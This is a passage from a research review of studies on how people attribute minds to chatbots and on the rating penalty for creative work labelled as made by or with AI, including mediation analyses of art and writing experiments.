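Other ways of presenting real systems have had mixed results. In *Portraying large language models as machines, tools or companions*, people who watched a short video presenting chatbots as companions attributed more mental capacities to them than people who watched videos presenting them as machines or tools. Participants across the study attributed capacities in Weisman and colleagues' "mind" category most readily, followed by "heart" and then "body". Stone, however, found that it made no difference whether a news story used humanlike or computational metaphors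 for a chatbot. Perhaps people are more likely to notice a portrayal when a whole video is devoted to it than when it appears only as a metaphor in a news story.

Changing what people believe a system is seems to affect how much mind they see in it more than changing the adjectives used to describe it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people chatted with bots that asked about their health, work and social lives. They rated the bot introduced as a human called Sam higher on both agency and experience. A robot's appearance also matters. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people are much more likely to think a realistic humanoid robot capable of independent action and emotional experience if it has eyes.

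### Seeing what a chatbot can do

People can come to see more mind in a chatbot without anyone making claims about its mind. *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023) showed people only three short prompts with ChatGPT's replies, according to Ladak and colleagues. Participants' ratings of agency and experience both went up.

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) extended this to four experiments, which also used the chatbots LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read examples of a chatbot's replies and others talked to one, and both groups tended to see more mind afterwards. The increase was consistent for agency but appeared only in some cases for experience, according to QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a column on the research.

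Reading examples sometimes changed people's views more than having a conversation did. The column attributes this to many participants using the chatbot like a search engine. They asked it plain factual questions and never saw it being funny or inventive, while the examples had been picked to show a wider range. If that is right, the effect of exposure depends on what people see the chatbot do, and someone who asks it for train times every day may see less mind in it than someone who once read a good joke it wrote.

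*AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" and references to the speaker's own past as examples of such cues. Knowledge may count for less because people already expect a computer to know things.

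This can happen to experts too. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, based on how it discussed emotions and itself. The survey found that the same cue could make a chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. For example, one reader might find "I might be wrong" thoughtful, while another might see it as a canned disclaimer.

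Banks and Li cite research suggesting that people see more mind in an AI companion when it seeks a relationship with them, talks about emotions and remembers earlier conversations. Their own experiment changed only the description, so it can't show how much difference these behaviours make. The size of the effect would be worth knowing because companies can adjust these behaviours without making a chatbot more capable.

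Exposure to a chatbot might also raise people's ratings of themselves. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), a doctoral thesis covering eleven experiments, Jacobs found that people who had just seen what a chatbot could do rated themselves higher on agency and experience. They also became less inclined to think these capacities are uniquely human. So a higher rating for the chatbot doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between it and a person.

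### Who is judging

How much mind people see in AI depends partly on the perceiver. Jacobs and colleagues found that people who generally tend more to see human qualities in nonhuman things also saw more mind in chatbots. But this tendency doesn't explain the effect of descriptions. In the first two Corion experiments, participants answered questions such as how far a tree has a mind of its own, and the descriptions had similar effects after the researchers controlled for their answers.

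In Jacobs's thesis, lonelier people attributed more experience to chatbots but no more agency, though this depended on how much they had used chatbots before. This may be because a lonely person has more reason to care whether a chatbot feels something for them than whether it can plan. Banks and Li cite a review which found that older people and people who enjoy thinking hard see less mind in AI.

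Jacobs and colleagues and Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 survey both found that people who have used chatbots more tend to see more mind in them. The exposure experiments give some evidence that use itself makes chatbots seem more minded. But people who find a chatbot thoughtful and sympathetic are also more likely to keep talking to it, so some of the link probably runs the other way.

### Have people come to see more mind in AI since 2023?

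In mid-2023, 33% of Colombatto and Fleming's respondents said that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences. Thirteen months later, 43% of respondents gave that answer on the same scale. This is the only direct comparison over time, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if better systems or more use made people see more mind.

A gap of ten points is more than chance would usually produce with samples of 300 and 410. The 2024 study added the advice task about countries, which could have influenced the answers. Colombatto and colleagues checked this by comparing people who did the task before rating ChatGPT with those who did it afterwards. Those who did the task first gave somewhat higher consciousness ratings, averaging 24.18 against 18.71, so the task is unlikely to have caused the fall. Still, the comparison rests on one question asked of different people at two dates, so it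 is decent evidence against a steep rise between 2023 and 2024 but weak evidence of a real decline.

Over a longer period, perceived experience has hardly changed. In a 2007 study, respondents rated the robot Kismet's capacity for experience about the same as a dead woman's. Nearly two decades later, people rated ChatGPT's capacity for feeling about the same as a rock's, even though it can discuss grief fluently. Changes in perceived agency over that period are harder to judge because the 2007 scores were only relative.

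The newest figures look similar to those from 2024. Before meeting Jackie, the passers-by in Banks and Li's 2026 paper rated AI in general at 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. On a scale from 0 to 100, those ratings are 54 and 22, compared with 59 and 12 for ChatGPT in 2024. The higher rating for experience means little because the sample was tiny and the questions were different.

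Any rise in how much mind people see in AI systems would most likely be in perceived agency, now that some systems carry out long tasks with little supervision. People can watch a system make a plan and follow it, whereas any feelings it had would not be visible. Asking comparable samples the same questions about planning and self-control every year would be a good test.

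## Do people rate the same work lower when they are told AI made it or helped?

People usually rate the same work slightly lower when they are told AI made it or helped. A series of experiments on creative writing found an average drop of about 6%. Most studies of pictures, music and slogans also find a drop, but its size varies and a few find none. It is harder to explain why ratings often fall about as much for AI-assisted work as for work made by AI alone.

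### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024 (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, 2026). They preregistered all 16, recording their design and planned analysis before collecting data, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

Each participant read one poem or story, usually by ChatGPT, and rated it on measures such as creativity, quality or appeal. Some were told that an AI system had written it and others that a person had. The person was described as "a poet" in the first experiment, but only as "a participant in a prior study" in the rest. That description is fairly modest, so admiration for the author is unlikely to explain the gap in ratings.

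Ratings were significantly lower under the AI label in 14 of the 16 experiments. *The authenticity penalty*, an article for publishers, reports an average effect of d = 0.24 and describes it as small but meaningful. With an effect of that size, a random reader who thought a person wrote the piece would rate it higher than a random reader who saw the AI label about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

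Raj and colleagues also found the discount when people had written the work, so it wasn't a reaction to poor writing by ChatGPT. Their last experiment used five short stories that won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022. An AI label lowered the stories' ratings by 0.393 points, slightly more than the average drop in the experiments that used ChatGPT's writing.

They also tested whether telling readers that AI wrote a piece lowers ratings more for some kinds of writing than for others. They found no reliable difference between poems and prose, first-person and third-person narration, or cheerful and sad pieces. In one experiment with 2,739 people, the drop in creativity and enjoyment ratings seemed smaller when the characters were aliens, but a follow-up with 3,510 people didn't find this again. Asking readers to judge a piece by its artistry or by its objective quality and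 coherence also made no detectable difference.

In the first five experiments, people rated both their enjoyment of a piece and its quality. The AI label lowered enjoyment ratings in all five. It lowered quality ratings less consistently, though it still did so in several. This fits the idea that a label affects appreciation more than judgments of quality, but the difference isn't large.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported in March 2023 that disclosing the use of AI had "no meaningful effect" on how people rated creative content. The first of the 16 experiments dates from the same month, and it showed a small but significant fall in ratings under one method of analysis and none under another. Raj and colleagues suggest that later experiments may have given clearer results because the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off, or because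 they used different kinds of text and a better version of ChatGPT. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Pictures, music and slogans

For visual art, there is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, grouped what viewers had rated into three kinds of response:

| What viewers judged | Studies | Average fall under an AI label |
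|---|---|---|
| Basic visual features, such as colour and shape | 6 | Small |
| Feelings and value, such as beauty, liking and awe | 27 | Small |
| Meaning, such as profundity, creativity and the skill involved | 26 | Moderate |

The discount is largest for the judgments that depend most on guesses about the maker. This could be because viewers care about the maker's mind, or because they believe AI pictures take no skill. The lower ratings of colour are harder to explain, since both groups saw the same colours. Only six studies measured features like colour, so this result is the least certain of the three.

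Results varied across studies by more than chance and the factors De Rooij tested could explain. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the drop in ratings was larger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. Ratings of abstract art dropped more than those of representational art on meaning, but less on emotional connection. De Rooij concludes that the bias probably isn't a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

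Newer studies of pictures have found fairly large effects. In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 60 Chinese students 80 AI-made paintings, half labeled "Created by AI" and half labeled with the name of an invented painter. The students rated the paintings with a painter's name higher on creativity, beauty, delicacy and liking, with d between 0.63 and 0.92. A separate group who saw no labels rated the two sets about equally, so differences between the paintings don't explain the gap. The d values are probably too high, because the calculation seems to treat each student's two sets of ratings as unrelated. Even so, the effect looks clearly larger than the one for writing. The effect for paintings shrank in a later experiment, when Zhang and colleagues asked people to apply scientific criteria instead of artistic ones.

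Xiong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, showed students both human and AI works, each labeled sometimes as human-made and sometimes as AI-made. Students judged three-line poems and oil paintings less creative when they were labeled as AI-made, whether a human or AI had made them.

Results for music are mixed. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes experiments in which naming an AI as the composer lowered people's liking for classical excerpts, but did not consistently do so for electronic music. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) cites a study of contemporary pop that found no systematic bias, and another that found bias among people who play Irish folk music. One explanation is that the label matters most where listeners expect a human performer or a tradition.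 People who like electronic music already expect machines to be involved, so they may not mind much that a machine also wrote the tune.

Most of these participants were students or people who take online surveys for money, but the discount also appears in more representative samples. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, used national panels with 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants judged the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water, but half read that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI-powered marketing software had. The second group rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive. The discount therefore isn't limited to work that people expect to express feelings.

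### When a person uses AI

Work that a person made with AI's help is probably more common than work by AI alone, and most artists use AI this way. De Rooij criticizes many label studies for presenting AI as an artist working by itself, which may provoke stronger reactions than real practice would. If so, ratings should drop less when people are told that a person was in charge.

Raj and colleagues found that readers marked a piece of writing down about as much when told a participant had used AI as a tool to produce it as when told AI had written it. They then compared three labels directly by telling separate groups, 665 readers in all, that a piece was written by an AI model, by a participant, or by a participant using an AI model. Both labels that mentioned AI lowered the piece's appeal. The label for AI-assisted work lowered it slightly more than the label for AI alone, though the difference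 could easily be due to chance.

The experiment with the prize-winning stories, all written by people, repeated this comparison with 1,572 readers. Readers rated the stories lower by nearly the same amount whether they thought that AI had written them (0.393 points) or that a person had written them using AI (0.390 points).

This is some evidence against the simplest version of the idea that a maker's mind matters, which predicts that AI-assisted work should be rated only slightly lower. But the label didn't say what the participant had used the AI model for. It could have suggested a title or written every word, and readers who assumed it wrote everything would have had good reason to treat the two labels alike.

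#### Editing and drafting

The kind of AI help matters to readers when they know what it was. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers worked alone, some had ChatGPT polish their own drafts, and some had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions. The researchers then asked 786 other people to rate the pieces from one to five stars, and told only about half of them how each piece had been written.

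Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered the ratings of both argumentative essays and stories. Disclosing that it had only edited the text lowered the ratings of stories but did not significantly lower those of essays. So people seem to accept AI editing more readily in argumentative essays than in stories.

The effect of disclosing AI use varied a lot among raters. When told that ChatGPT had drafted an essay, raters who were confident in their own writing scored it 0.32 stars lower, and less confident raters scored it 0.23 lower. Disclosure had no significant effect on the less confident group in the other comparisons. In some cases, disclosure also made raters disagree more about the same piece, most clearly for essays that ChatGPT had drafted and stories it had edited.

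Work can still get a high rating after a discount for AI use. In this study, pieces that ChatGPT had drafted got higher ratings than pieces by people working alone, and they may still have been rated higher after disclosure. The writers chose how to work, so the comparison doesn't show that using ChatGPT improved anyone's writing. But if AI raises a piece's rating by more than disclosure lowers it, an author who discloses AI use still gets a higher rating than they would have without AI.

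#### Ideas and layouts

In *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, Messer (2024) asked whether it matters at which stage an artist uses AI. In the first of three experiments, 278 people saw the same landscape painting and read one of four accounts of how it was made. The idea came either from the artist's own inspiration or from brainstorming with a chatbot, and the layout came either from her imagination or from an AI tool that offered several compositions for her to arrange. In every account, the artist then painted the picture herself in oils.

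| Idea | Layout | Liking (10-point scale) | How far it counts as art (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Artist | 7.90 | 8.25 |
| With AI | Artist | 7.40 | 7.96 |
| Artist | With AI | 6.35 | 5.90 |
| With AI | With AI | 7.01 | 6.66 |

AI help with the layout lowered ratings of the painting much more than AI help with the idea. People also admired the artist less if she had used AI at either stage. Messer concludes that audiences find it more acceptable to get an idea from AI than to have AI carry one out.

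In the table, people liked the painting more when AI had helped with both the brainstorming and the layout than when it had helped only with the layout, which is puzzling. Brainstorming with the chatbot lowered liking when the artist designed the layout and raised it when AI did, so the two effects cancel out in the overall average. With only about 70 people per version, the order of the three AI versions isn't reliable, and the results don't show that artists can get ideas from AI without lowering liking.

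The drop from 7.90 to 6.35 is about d = 0.7, three times the average effect for writing, even though a person did all the painting. The procedure may have inflated the drop by drawing more attention to AI than a gallery visit usually would. Participants saw a picture of each AI tool's interface, and just before rating the painting they answered questions about whether the artist had used the tools.

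Two smaller experiments found cases where ratings dropped less. Participants thought more highly of a picture when the artist had trained the AI on a curated set of their own paintings than when the artist had only typed instructions into an off-the-shelf image generator. Ratings also dropped less for images that people see as commercial, such as stock pictures.

The studies by Li and colleagues and Messer suggest that people mark down AI-assisted work more when they think AI decided more of its form, such as the wording of a story or the composition of a painting. If they are told only that AI was used, they have to guess how much it decided, and readers in the writing experiments apparently guessed that it was a lot. A good test would be to show readers the same story with labels ranging from "AI checked the spelling" to "AI wrote the first draft" and ask how much of the story they think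 the person wrote.

### Do people mark AI down or mark humans up?

The gap in ratings between work labelled as AI-made and work labelled as human-made could come from a penalty for AI, a premium for humans, or both. If people only penalise AI, labels on AI work help human artists only by making competing work less appealing. If people favour humans, a label saying that a person made something could itself become valuable.

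The best evidence that people favour human work is a contrast effect. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people judged the same human-labelled picture more creative when they saw it among AI-labelled pictures than among other human-labelled ones. The spread of AI art could therefore make some human art seem more creative, contrary to the common fear that it will make human creativity seem worthless.

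The contrast effect also helps explain why estimates of the discount vary so much. The same research found that the bias against AI weakened considerably when participants didn't compare human and AI work directly. The Chinese students who rated 80 paintings saw both labels repeatedly, while each reader in the 16 writing experiments saw only one piece. The students may also have guessed the experiment's purpose. The smaller figure from the writing experiments is probably a better guide to how someone reacts to a single labelled poem, and the larger figure from the painting study to how they choose between pictures in a shop that labels both kinds.

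In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, learning that someone had written a piece without AI didn't significantly change its ratings, while learning that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered them. But the raters who learned nothing about AI had read that online workers wrote the pieces, so they probably already assumed that the authors were human, and a human label couldn't add much. As more people suspect that any unlabelled picture or essay is by AI, the human label may matter more and the AI label less.

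Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that labels can overturn a preference. They used *Exercises in Style* by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 different styles. For 30 of the styles, they had the AI model GPT-4 write its own version. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of the two versions better matched the style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw true labels and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version:

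| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, but accurate labels erased that preference. Labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points in all, and the AI models' choices by 34.3 points.

Despite the title, we can't tell from this experiment whether people favoured humans or penalised AI, because every labelled choice paired a human label with an AI one. The human label also named Queneau, so some of the shift among people may come from respect for a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin found about the same shift with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested those only on AI judges.

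The result for AI models matters because companies and researchers increasingly use them to grade writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias from human text and preferences during training. If so, a learned association between "AI" and "inferior" can lower ratings, and human readers could have learned the same association without thinking about the maker's mind.

### Does the discount change what people do?

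In an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025), 654 people read the beginning of a short story by GPT-4, labelled as written by either a human author or ChatGPT. Those who saw the AI label rated it lower on qualities such as authenticity and literary merit. But they spent as long reading it, and were willing to pay as much money and do as much work to read the ending. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing.

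The ratings may partly express what people think about AI in general, and the wish to know how a story ends may be a better sign of how much they liked it. Or wanting to know the ending may have little to do with appreciation, since people also finish thrillers they think are badly written. I lean towards the second explanation for the payment and the first for some of the ratings, but the experiment doesn't show which is right.

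For pictures, the label seems to affect what people say they would buy. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments on music and visual art with 1,708 people, and in all four people appreciated work less when it was labelled as AI-made. In the experiment on art posters, people were also less willing to buy a poster labelled as AI-made, but no money changed hands, so this is closer to a rating than to the choices in Abel and Johnson's study.

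The clearest effect on behaviour was on whether people offered work of their own. At the end of the study of water slogans, Nikolova and colleagues invited everyone to suggest a slogan. About 26% did so, and the share was 3.4 percentage points lower among people who thought AI had written the earlier slogans. The difference came mainly from the Dutch sample. In their Brookings summary, *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers suggest that people may put in less effort if they think AI has already done the creative part, even when they don't trust AI or like what it made.

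### Is the discount shrinking?

The discount showed no sign of declining up to the middle of 2024. It lasted throughout the 15 months of the writing experiments, while chatbots improved quickly and many more people started using them. The slogan study, run in early 2025, and the study of Queneau's styles, run between April and June of that year, also found a bias against AI. None of these studies repeated an earlier one with the same works and labels, though, so they can't rule out a gradual decline.

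The main reason to expect the bias to decline is that some groups show less of it. De Rooij's meta-analysis found a weaker bias in younger people, and he thinks resistance to AI art may fade as resistance to photography did. Xiong and colleagues found that students who had more exposure to AI or studied science and technology marked AI work down less.

I doubt that we can predict much about the future from either result. A meta-analysis usually compares studies whose participants were older or younger on average, and those studies may differ in other ways. For example, many young samples consist of students in a laboratory, and De Rooij also found less bias in laboratories than online. People who like AI tend to use it more, so their attitudes may explain their exposure to it, rather than the reverse. The 16 writing experiments, which were much larger, found no consistent differences by age,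 other demographics or familiarity with AI.

The comparison with photography also assumes that audiences will come to see AI as they see a camera, as a tool that an artist uses. Raj and colleagues described AI to their readers in almost exactly those terms, and the readers still rated the writing lower.

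## Does seeing less mind in the maker account for the lower ratings?

Seeing less mind in the maker often accounts statistically for the lower ratings, but the studies so far don't show that it causes them. An AI label reliably makes people see less mind in the maker, and people who see less mind tend to appreciate the work less. This could be because the maker's mind matters to how people judge the work, or because people who like a work credit its maker with a richer mind.

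### Two experiments with abstract pictures

The most direct test comes from two art experiments by Messingschlager and Appel, with 176 participants in Germany and 381 in the US. Some participants read a biography of the supposed artist, Mika J. Baker, who was born in 1956 and studied at Dartmouth College. The others read a short explanation of AI in the arts and learned that an AI had made the picture. Each participant then saw one of four abstract pictures, all made by an early image generator, and rated how moving and beautiful it was from 1 to 7. Baker was fictional, and the biography was deliberately short so that a distinguished career wouldn't sway participants.

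The label barely changed how much people appreciated the pictures. In Experiment 1, the average rating was 2.54 for pictures labeled as Baker's and 2.53 for those labeled as AI's. In Experiment 2, the averages were 2.60 and 2.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people saw much less mind in the artist when the picture was labeled as AI's, and especially less capacity to feel.

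These experiments were too small to reliably detect an AI discount of ordinary size, so they don't show that the pictures were exempt from it. The average effect in the 16 writing experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans was d = 0.24, which would be about a third of a point on this scale. In Experiment 2, the plausible range for the label's effect ran from a fall of 0.40 points to a rise of 0.15, so a discount of that size is still possible. The pictures also averaged only 2.5 out of 7, which left little room for the label to lower their ratings. Messingschlager and Appel considered this problem and thought the spread of the scores was evidence against it.

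### Splitting the effect in two

A label that leaves ratings unchanged overall may still lower them in one way and raise them in another. A mediation analysis tests for this by splitting the label's total effect into an indirect effect, which operates through perceived mind, and a direct effect, which is everything else.

For perceived experience in Experiment 1, the calculation goes like this:

1. Compare the two groups' views of the artist. People gave the AI 1.58 points less experience than they gave Baker, on a scale from 1 to 5.
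2. Compare people who read the same label. Those who gave the artist one point more experience appreciated the picture 0.44 points more, on average.
3. Multiply the two numbers. A loss of 1.58 points of experience, at 0.44 points of appreciation each, gives an indirect effect of about −0.70.

The total effect was only −0.02, and the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total, so the direct effect was +0.68. Taken literally, the AI label made people like the picture less by making its maker seem unfeeling, but raised their liking by about the same amount for some other reason.

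Messingschlager and Appel ran the same calculation for agency, and repeated both in Experiment 2:

| | Agency, Exp. 1 | Experience, Exp. 1 | Agency, Exp. 2 | Experience, Exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the AI label on perceived mind | −0.48 | −1.58 | −1.31 | −1.94 |
| Appreciation per extra point of perceived mind | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Indirect effect | −0.15 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.71 |
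| Direct effect | +0.14 | +0.68 | +0.57 | +0.59 |
| Total effect | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

All four indirect effects were statistically significant. Messingschlager and Appel tested them by bootstrapping, drawing 5,000 new samples at random from their own data and recalculating the indirect effect each time. For experience in Experiment 1, 95% of the results fell between −1.06 and −0.37. That range excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect, but the test does not show which variable influences which.

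Because ratings of agency and experience overlap so much, the two indirect effects from the same experiment can't be added. The −0.70 for agency and −0.71 for experience in Experiment 2 are probably largely the same effect. Experience looks much more important than agency in Experiment 1, but the difference disappears in Experiment 2.

### The part that nobody could explain

The positive direct effect surprised Messingschlager and Appel, and they designed Experiment 2 partly to explain it. They proposed that people expect little from AI art, so an AI picture is more likely to exceed their expectations, which raises its rating. They therefore asked participants whether the picture was worse or better than they had expected.

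The average answer was the same for both labels, so surprise can't have offset the loss of perceived mind. In the model with agency, adding these answers shrank the direct effect from 0.57 to 0.22, but that is weak evidence of such an offset. The answers correlated with appreciation at .76, so they are nearly a second measure of how much people liked the picture, and controlling for them would shrink almost any link with appreciation. The direct effect and the path through agency must still add up to −0.13, so the path through agency must have shrunk too, from −0.70 to about −0.35.

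Messingschlager and Appel suggest instead that people may value AI art as a new style that offers an unpredictable view of familiar things. Novelty could have a similar effect. They asked participants three questions about how new and interesting the picture was, but left the answers out of the appreciation score so that excitement about the technology wouldn't distort it. Including the answers hardly changed the results of Experiment 1, which is weak evidence against novelty as the missing factor.

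The direct effect may instead be a by-product of the method. Imagine two viewers who both rate the artist's capacity to feel at 2.5 out of 5. Anna read that an AI made the picture, and her rating is above her group's average of 1.74. Ben read about Mika J. Baker, and his rating is below his group's average of 3.32. If people who like a picture tend to rate its maker's capacity to feel more highly, Anna probably likes the picture more than most people in her group, and Ben probably likes it less than most in his.

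A mediation analysis estimates the label's effect among people who see equal amounts of mind in the artist, so it in effect compares Anna with Ben. The AI label will then seem to raise appreciation, even if it has no influence on how much anyone likes the picture. On this account, the label only lowers ratings of the artist's mind, and the analysis turns that single effect into a negative path and a positive one that cancel out.

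This account is simpler, because without it two unrelated influences would have had to cancel almost exactly in two different countries. But it holds only if how much people like a picture affects what they say about the artist's mind.

### Which came first?

It is quite possible that participants' reactions to the picture influenced how much mind they saw in the artist, because they rated the artist's mind after seeing the picture in both experiments. In Experiment 1, they had also already rated the picture.

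A small effect of liking on perceived experience could also explain the data from Experiment 1. According to a calculation from the correlations that Messingschlager and Appel report, the data would fit exactly as well if each extra point of appreciation led people to credit the artist with 0.18 points more experience as they do under the paper's own account, in which each extra point of experience raises appreciation by 0.44 points. No statistical test on these data can distinguish the two accounts.

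A third factor could also produce the link without either rating affecting the other. People who love abstract art may enjoy the pictures more and also think that artists in general feel deeply. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content. Participants answered both sets of questions by rating their agreement, so these people would give high ratings for both mind and appreciation.

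Random assignment doesn't help separate these three explanations, because people were randomly assigned to labels, not to how much mind they saw under a given label. With the label held constant, perceived mind accounts for between 6% and 13% of the variation in appreciation in the four analyses, and any mixture of the three explanations could produce that relationship.

Asking about the artist's mind before showing the picture would prevent people's liking for the picture from influencing their answers. Third factors could still affect both those answers and the ratings of the picture, so experiments that change how much mind an AI seems to have are a better test. Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, note that most studies examine how existing attitudes to AI affect the experience of AI art, and few examine how that experience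 affects perceptions of AI.

### The same analysis where ratings did fall

The writing experiments by Raj and colleagues are a fairer test in one respect, because the AI label did lower ratings in them. Many of these experiments also measured something close to perceived mind. Readers rated how well the author understood human feelings and experiences, the author's emotional and cognitive capabilities, and how far the author had the "heart" capacities, such as guilt and pride, described by Weisman and colleagues.

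In the largest experiment with such questions, 3,590 people read a short story. The AI label lowered ratings of the story's appeal by 0.45 points and of how well the author understood human feelings by 1.07 points. Each additional point of understanding was associated with 0.47 more points of appeal. Multiplying 0.47 by the 1.07-point drop in understanding gives an indirect effect of −0.50, slightly larger than the total drop in appeal, and the direct effect was indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this result if the AI label lowered ratings by making the author seem to understand less.

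In seven experiments, at least one of the measures of perceived mind accounted for the lower ratings. In another, none did, apparently because readers were rating AI in general instead of the author. In the experiment with prize-winning stories, perceived emotional capabilities accounted for the lower ratings whether readers thought AI had written the story or a person had written it using AI.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because controlling for almost anything the researchers measured had the same effect. In an experiment with 3,510 people, the fall in ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment disappeared or reversed when the researchers controlled for any one of six measures, including how profound, meaningful and valuable the story was. Those three hardly explain why people enjoyed a story less, because they are other ways of saying that they did. Controlling for how much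 readers liked the author also had this effect, as did controlling for effort or authenticity, which Raj and colleagues consider the best explanation.

The ratings also can't show whether thinking or feeling matters more, because the two were so closely correlated. Ratings of emotional and cognitive capabilities correlated at between .85 and .89 in most of these experiments, about as closely as agency and experience did in the second art experiment.

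#### A person who used AI

Perceived mind also has trouble explaining why readers marked down AI-assisted writing about as much as writing by AI alone. Two of the experiments included a label saying that a participant had used AI as a tool. The table shows how far the emotional capability readers saw in the author, and the appeal of the piece, fell compared with a piece by a participant who used no AI:

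| | Person using AI as a tool | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional capability (experiment with 1,799 readers) | −0.64 | −1.23 |
| Appeal (same experiment) | −0.48 | −0.29 |
| Emotional capability (experiment with 856 readers) | −0.67 | −1.12 |
| Appeal (same experiment) | −0.38 | −0.42 |

The drop in ratings of emotional capability is surprising because the author was human, and readers had no reason to think that using AI makes a person unable to feel. They may have thought that someone with more to express wouldn't need the help, or they may have had the AI in mind when they answered.

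AI-assisted writing lost nearly as much appeal as writing by AI alone in one experiment and more in the other. If perceived mind drove the ratings, it should have lost only a little over half as much, because readers' ratings of its author's emotional capability fell by a little over half as much. The comparison is rough, since only about 200 people read each label, and the results are fairly close to this prediction in the smaller experiment but far from it in the larger one. When Raj and colleagues controlled for emotional capability in the larger experiment, the label for AI alone raised appeal by 0.28 points, the same unexplained positive effect seen in the art experiments.

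So something besides the author's perceived mind probably lowers ratings of AI-assisted work. For example, readers might disapprove of a person for taking a shortcut, but they wouldn't disapprove of a machine in that way.

### Feeling less in front of a picture

Ratings of appeal may be a poor measure of the effects of a missing mind, because people also use art to feel something and to imagine other people's lives. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) describes an argument that AI art must fail at both, because a creator that feels nothing has nothing to pass on.

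The difference in people's reported reactions is smaller than this argument implies. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (Agudo, Arrese and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 249 people, those who thought a human artist had made a work felt more emotion than those who thought an AI had, with averages of 4.09 and 3.17 (d = 0.35). The gap in how sensitive they judged the artist to be was about twice as large (d = 0.68). People who thought an AI had made the work still reported about three quarters as much emotion as the others.

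White and Ponce de Leon (2026), in *Less "awe"-some art*, asked whether believing that AI made a picture also reduces viewers' empathy for the people in it. They ran five experiments with 1,598 people, including museum visitors, online participants and passers-by. They propose that this belief reduces awe at the work, which in turn reduces empathy.

Petrova (2026), in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, describes the experiments one by one:

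- At two art museums, visitors looked at pictures of people in hardship, such as miners, garment workers and survivors of natural disasters. AI had made all the pictures, but half the visitors read that the artist was a person called Jamie Kendricks. Those who read that AI had made them felt less empathy for the people shown.
- With paintings that really were by human artists, the AI label still lowered empathy, so the quality of AI pictures can't be the cause.
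- With poems about love, nature or family, people felt less awe when they thought a computer program was the author, and the lower awe accounted statistically for the lower empathy.
- In the lobby of an office building, passers-by saw a painting of disaster survivors and could give part of their payment for taking part to charity. Those who thought AI had made the painting were less likely to give anything.
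- The last experiment, with a painting of tsunami survivors, looked at two ingredients of awe. People found the painting less vast when they thought it was by AI, and felt less need to adjust their way of thinking to take it in.

The researchers think people stop looking for meaning in a work once they believe AI made it. In Columbia Business School's *Why AI art leaves us unimpressed*, White says of such viewers, "They're not searching for that deeper meaning." This is a plausible way that seeing less mind in the maker could lower ratings, because viewers have little reason to work out what a picture means if they think nobody meant anything by it.

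The donation result is the most persuasive of the five, because giving up money is harder to dismiss as just expressing an opinion about AI. The link from awe to empathy is weaker evidence because it comes from another mediation analysis, and people who are easily moved probably report more awe and more empathy.

The experiments also don't show whether the maker's mind explains the results. A person's painting of tsunami survivors suggests that the painter saw the survivors, or at least studied photographs and tried to depict them accurately. An AI picture of survivors may show people who never existed. Viewers could reasonably feel less for invented victims, and give less on their behalf, without any view on whether the maker can feel. Telling viewers that both pictures show real survivors and are based on the same photograph would help separate the two explanations.

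### Imagining a story to music

Instrumental music gives a cleaner test in this respect because it doesn't depict anyone. Listeners often imagine a story with characters and events as they listen. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) suspected that people do this less when they think no composer is trying to tell them something.

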